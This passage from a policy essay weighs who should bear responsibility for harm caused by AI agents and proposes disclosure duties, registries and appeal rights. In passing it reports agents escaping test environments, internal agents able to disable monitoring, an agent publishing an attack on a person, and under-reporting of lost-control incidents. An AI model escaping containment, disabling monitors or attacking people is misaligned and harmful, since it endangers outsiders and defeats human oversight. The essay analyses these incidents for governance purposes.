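The suit shows that a public authority can learn things other outsiders can't. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, when it had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Not all of the 80 were successful attacks, and some may never have reached an outsider. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports, so even an authority with a subpoena may not know everything that happened.

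California wants each of the two named defendants to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. The state also wants an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which would probably protect outsiders more than the penalties.

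### The case for each party

Shavit and colleagues' example of the unwanted plane ticket showed that several parties can often prevent the same loss. It doesn't settle which of them should have the main responsibility, so the table compares the candidates.

| | Knowledge | Speed | Cost | Accountability | Reach over self-hosted agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher or model vendor | High for runs on its own servers | Seconds after a decision | Low for each agent, because one fix serves many | A known company, but one that often investigates itself | Almost none after release |
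| Operator | Knows the task and the agent's permissions | Fast if someone is watching | Low for a single agent | Good if the operator has a name and money | Full |
| Platform | Sees what happens on its own site | Fast | High in total, because every site pays | Answers to its customers but may have a rival agent | Good on its own site if it detects the agent |
| Shared infrastructure company | Sees many sites but little of the context | Fast | Low for each site | Weak, because blocked visitors are rarely its customers | Good for traffic that passes through it |
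| Public authority | Depends on reports, complaints and legal orders | Usually slow | Falls on taxpayers, and on companies that must comply | Courts and voters, unless it works in secret | Through police and courts, if it can find the operator |

The best argument for giving the publisher the power to act is that it can fix a fault once for everyone. Suppose one publisher's agents place mistaken orders that cost each of 5,000 shops $100 a year, or $500,000 in total. The publisher could prevent 80% of the mistakes for $150,000, which would save the shops $400,000. A shop could prevent 90% of its own losses with a $500 filter, but no shop would spend $500 to save $90. Unless the publisher has to pay for the losses, it has little financial reason to spend the $150,000 either.

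The argument weakens as more people run their own agents. If three-quarters of the mistakes came from self-hosted agents that the publisher couldn't update, its $150,000 fix would save only $100,000.

Publishers also don't always use the controls they have. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected within minutes on 20 September that an agent had escaped its test environment, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that OpenAI has also reported finding internal agents that could disable monitoring. Both are good reasons for someone outside the company to check its records.

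The case for holding the operator liable is strongest when the agent is self-hosted, because only the operator can switch it off. The operator also chose the task and decided how closely to watch the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running for days after it published the attack on Shambaugh, and the risk of paying damages might have led the operator to check on it sooner. But an anonymous operator has little to fear from liability, and a private individual may be unable to pay for a large loss.

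Platforms are well placed to act because the harm happens there and their limits work on every agent. But making them mainly responsible would make the victims pay. The boot retailer would have to buy protection against software that it didn't want and that somebody else profits from. Platforms would also have a respectable excuse to shut out all outside agents.

An infrastructure company can protect thousands of small sites that can't protect themselves. The Irregular case shows both the risk and the benefit of relying on one company, because its mistake affected several AI developers and one repair fixed it for all of them. But an infrastructure company often can't tell a mistaken order from an unusual but legitimate one, and it knows even less about what the shopper wanted.

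A public authority is too slow to stop most agents, but it can force a company to answer questions. It may then withhold the answers from the public. In June 2026 officials told the US centre that tests AI models to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A bill from Senator Edward Markey would create a separate five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks. The board would have no regulatory powers, which might make companies more willing to talk to it.

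### Dividing the responsibility

No single candidate does well on everything, so it seems better to assign responsibility by task. The company that holds the records should have to tell the victim. The operator should usually pay for harm first, since she chose to run the agent, and the publisher should pay when its product was defective or when it ran the agent itself. Platforms should set sensible limits on their own sites. A public authority should set the deadlines and punish companies that miss them.

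A reasonable deadline for telling outsiders would be 72 hours after a company finds evidence that its agent reached them. OpenAI would then have had to tell Services Australia by about 15 August instead of 10 September, and Anthropic would have had to tell the Philadelphia police by 1 October instead of 7 October. Even a short notice would be useful if it gave the time, the system involved and how sure the company was. Companies might send vague warnings about incidents that turned out to be nothing, but they could withdraw those later.

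The deadline would not shorten the 54 and 72 days that passed before the companies found those two incidents. It might discourage them from looking, because it wouldn't start until they found something. The duty to tell should therefore come with a duty to search, for example by reviewing, within 30 days, every test run that had internet access. This would be expensive for a company with billions of runs, though automated checks could cover most of them, and the company could reduce the cost by giving fewer test agents internet access.

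This division works least well for self-hosted agents, because there may be no company that holds records. Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to an identified person or company responsible for it. An organisation could then admit only registered agents. This would help the boot retailer find someone to hold responsible, but an operator who wants to cause harm won't register honestly. The paper lists participants outside the framework as one of its limits.

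### The power of a few intermediaries

A registry would also give somebody the power to decide which agents can take part in the economy. A few companies already have some of this power. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on models from three developers, and a small number of network companies handle traffic for a very large number of sites.

The danger for users is that shops relying on the same detection company will make the same mistakes. Suppose ten shops each wrongly block 1% of human customers. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten block a particular shopper is one in 100 billion billion, so a shopper blocked by one can almost certainly buy her boots from another. If all ten follow the same company's verdict, the chance is one in 100. She may never learn that the company exists, and it has little reason to help her because she isn't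 its customer.

Connected decisions also appeal to anyone who wants to exclude an agent for other reasons. A network company that sells its own agent could give rivals a worse score. A government could ask a vendor or registry to cut off agents that belong to its critics. A government could also do damage without bad intentions. In June, Anthropic could comply with an export order only by withdrawing two models from everyone.

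Separating some of the roles would reduce these risks. A detection company could report what it observed and how confident it is, and leave each shop to decide what to do. If there has to be a registry, several competing organisations could run parts of it, so that an operator refused by one could apply to another. But an operator with a bad record could then look for the most lenient organisation, so the organisations would need to share findings of serious abuse and give operators a way to contest them.

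### Appeal for people and agents wrongly blocked

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a useful model for appeals. It requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain decisions such as closing a user's account and to let users challenge them free of charge for six months afterward. Platforms can't leave the outcome of a complaint entirely to software. The law covers services that host users' content or listings, so it would apply to a large marketplace but not to a retailer that sells only its own goods.

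US credit-reporting law is a closer parallel to the problem of shared detectors. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report has to tell them which agency supplied it, and they can ask the agency to correct mistakes. A shop that turns away a shopper on a detection company's advice could similarly be required to name the company.

A month-long appeal doesn't help someone who wants to buy boots today, so the retailer should first offer her another way to finish the order, such as confirming it on her phone. In the earlier example, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate wrongly flagged 9,800 people in a month. If 5% of them complained and each complaint took ten minutes, the retailer would need about 82 hours of staff time. Most of those people wouldn't need to complain if they could confirm the order themselves.

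Operators need a faster and more thorough process when a vendor suspends their account, because a business may depend on that account. The vendor should be able to act immediately in an emergency, but the suspension could lapse after three days unless someone who wasn't involved in the first decision has reviewed the evidence. The vendor would have to tell the operator which actions caused the suspension. It could keep its detection methods secret, since an attacker would use them to avoid being caught again.

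If the vendor was wrong to suspend an account, restoring it may not be enough. A travel firm whose booking agent is down for three days loses sales it can't recover, and vendors' contracts often limit what they have to pay. A refund for the lost service plus a modest fixed payment would give the vendor a reason to check before it acts. The payment shouldn't be so large that the vendor hesitates to stop an agent attacking a hospital.
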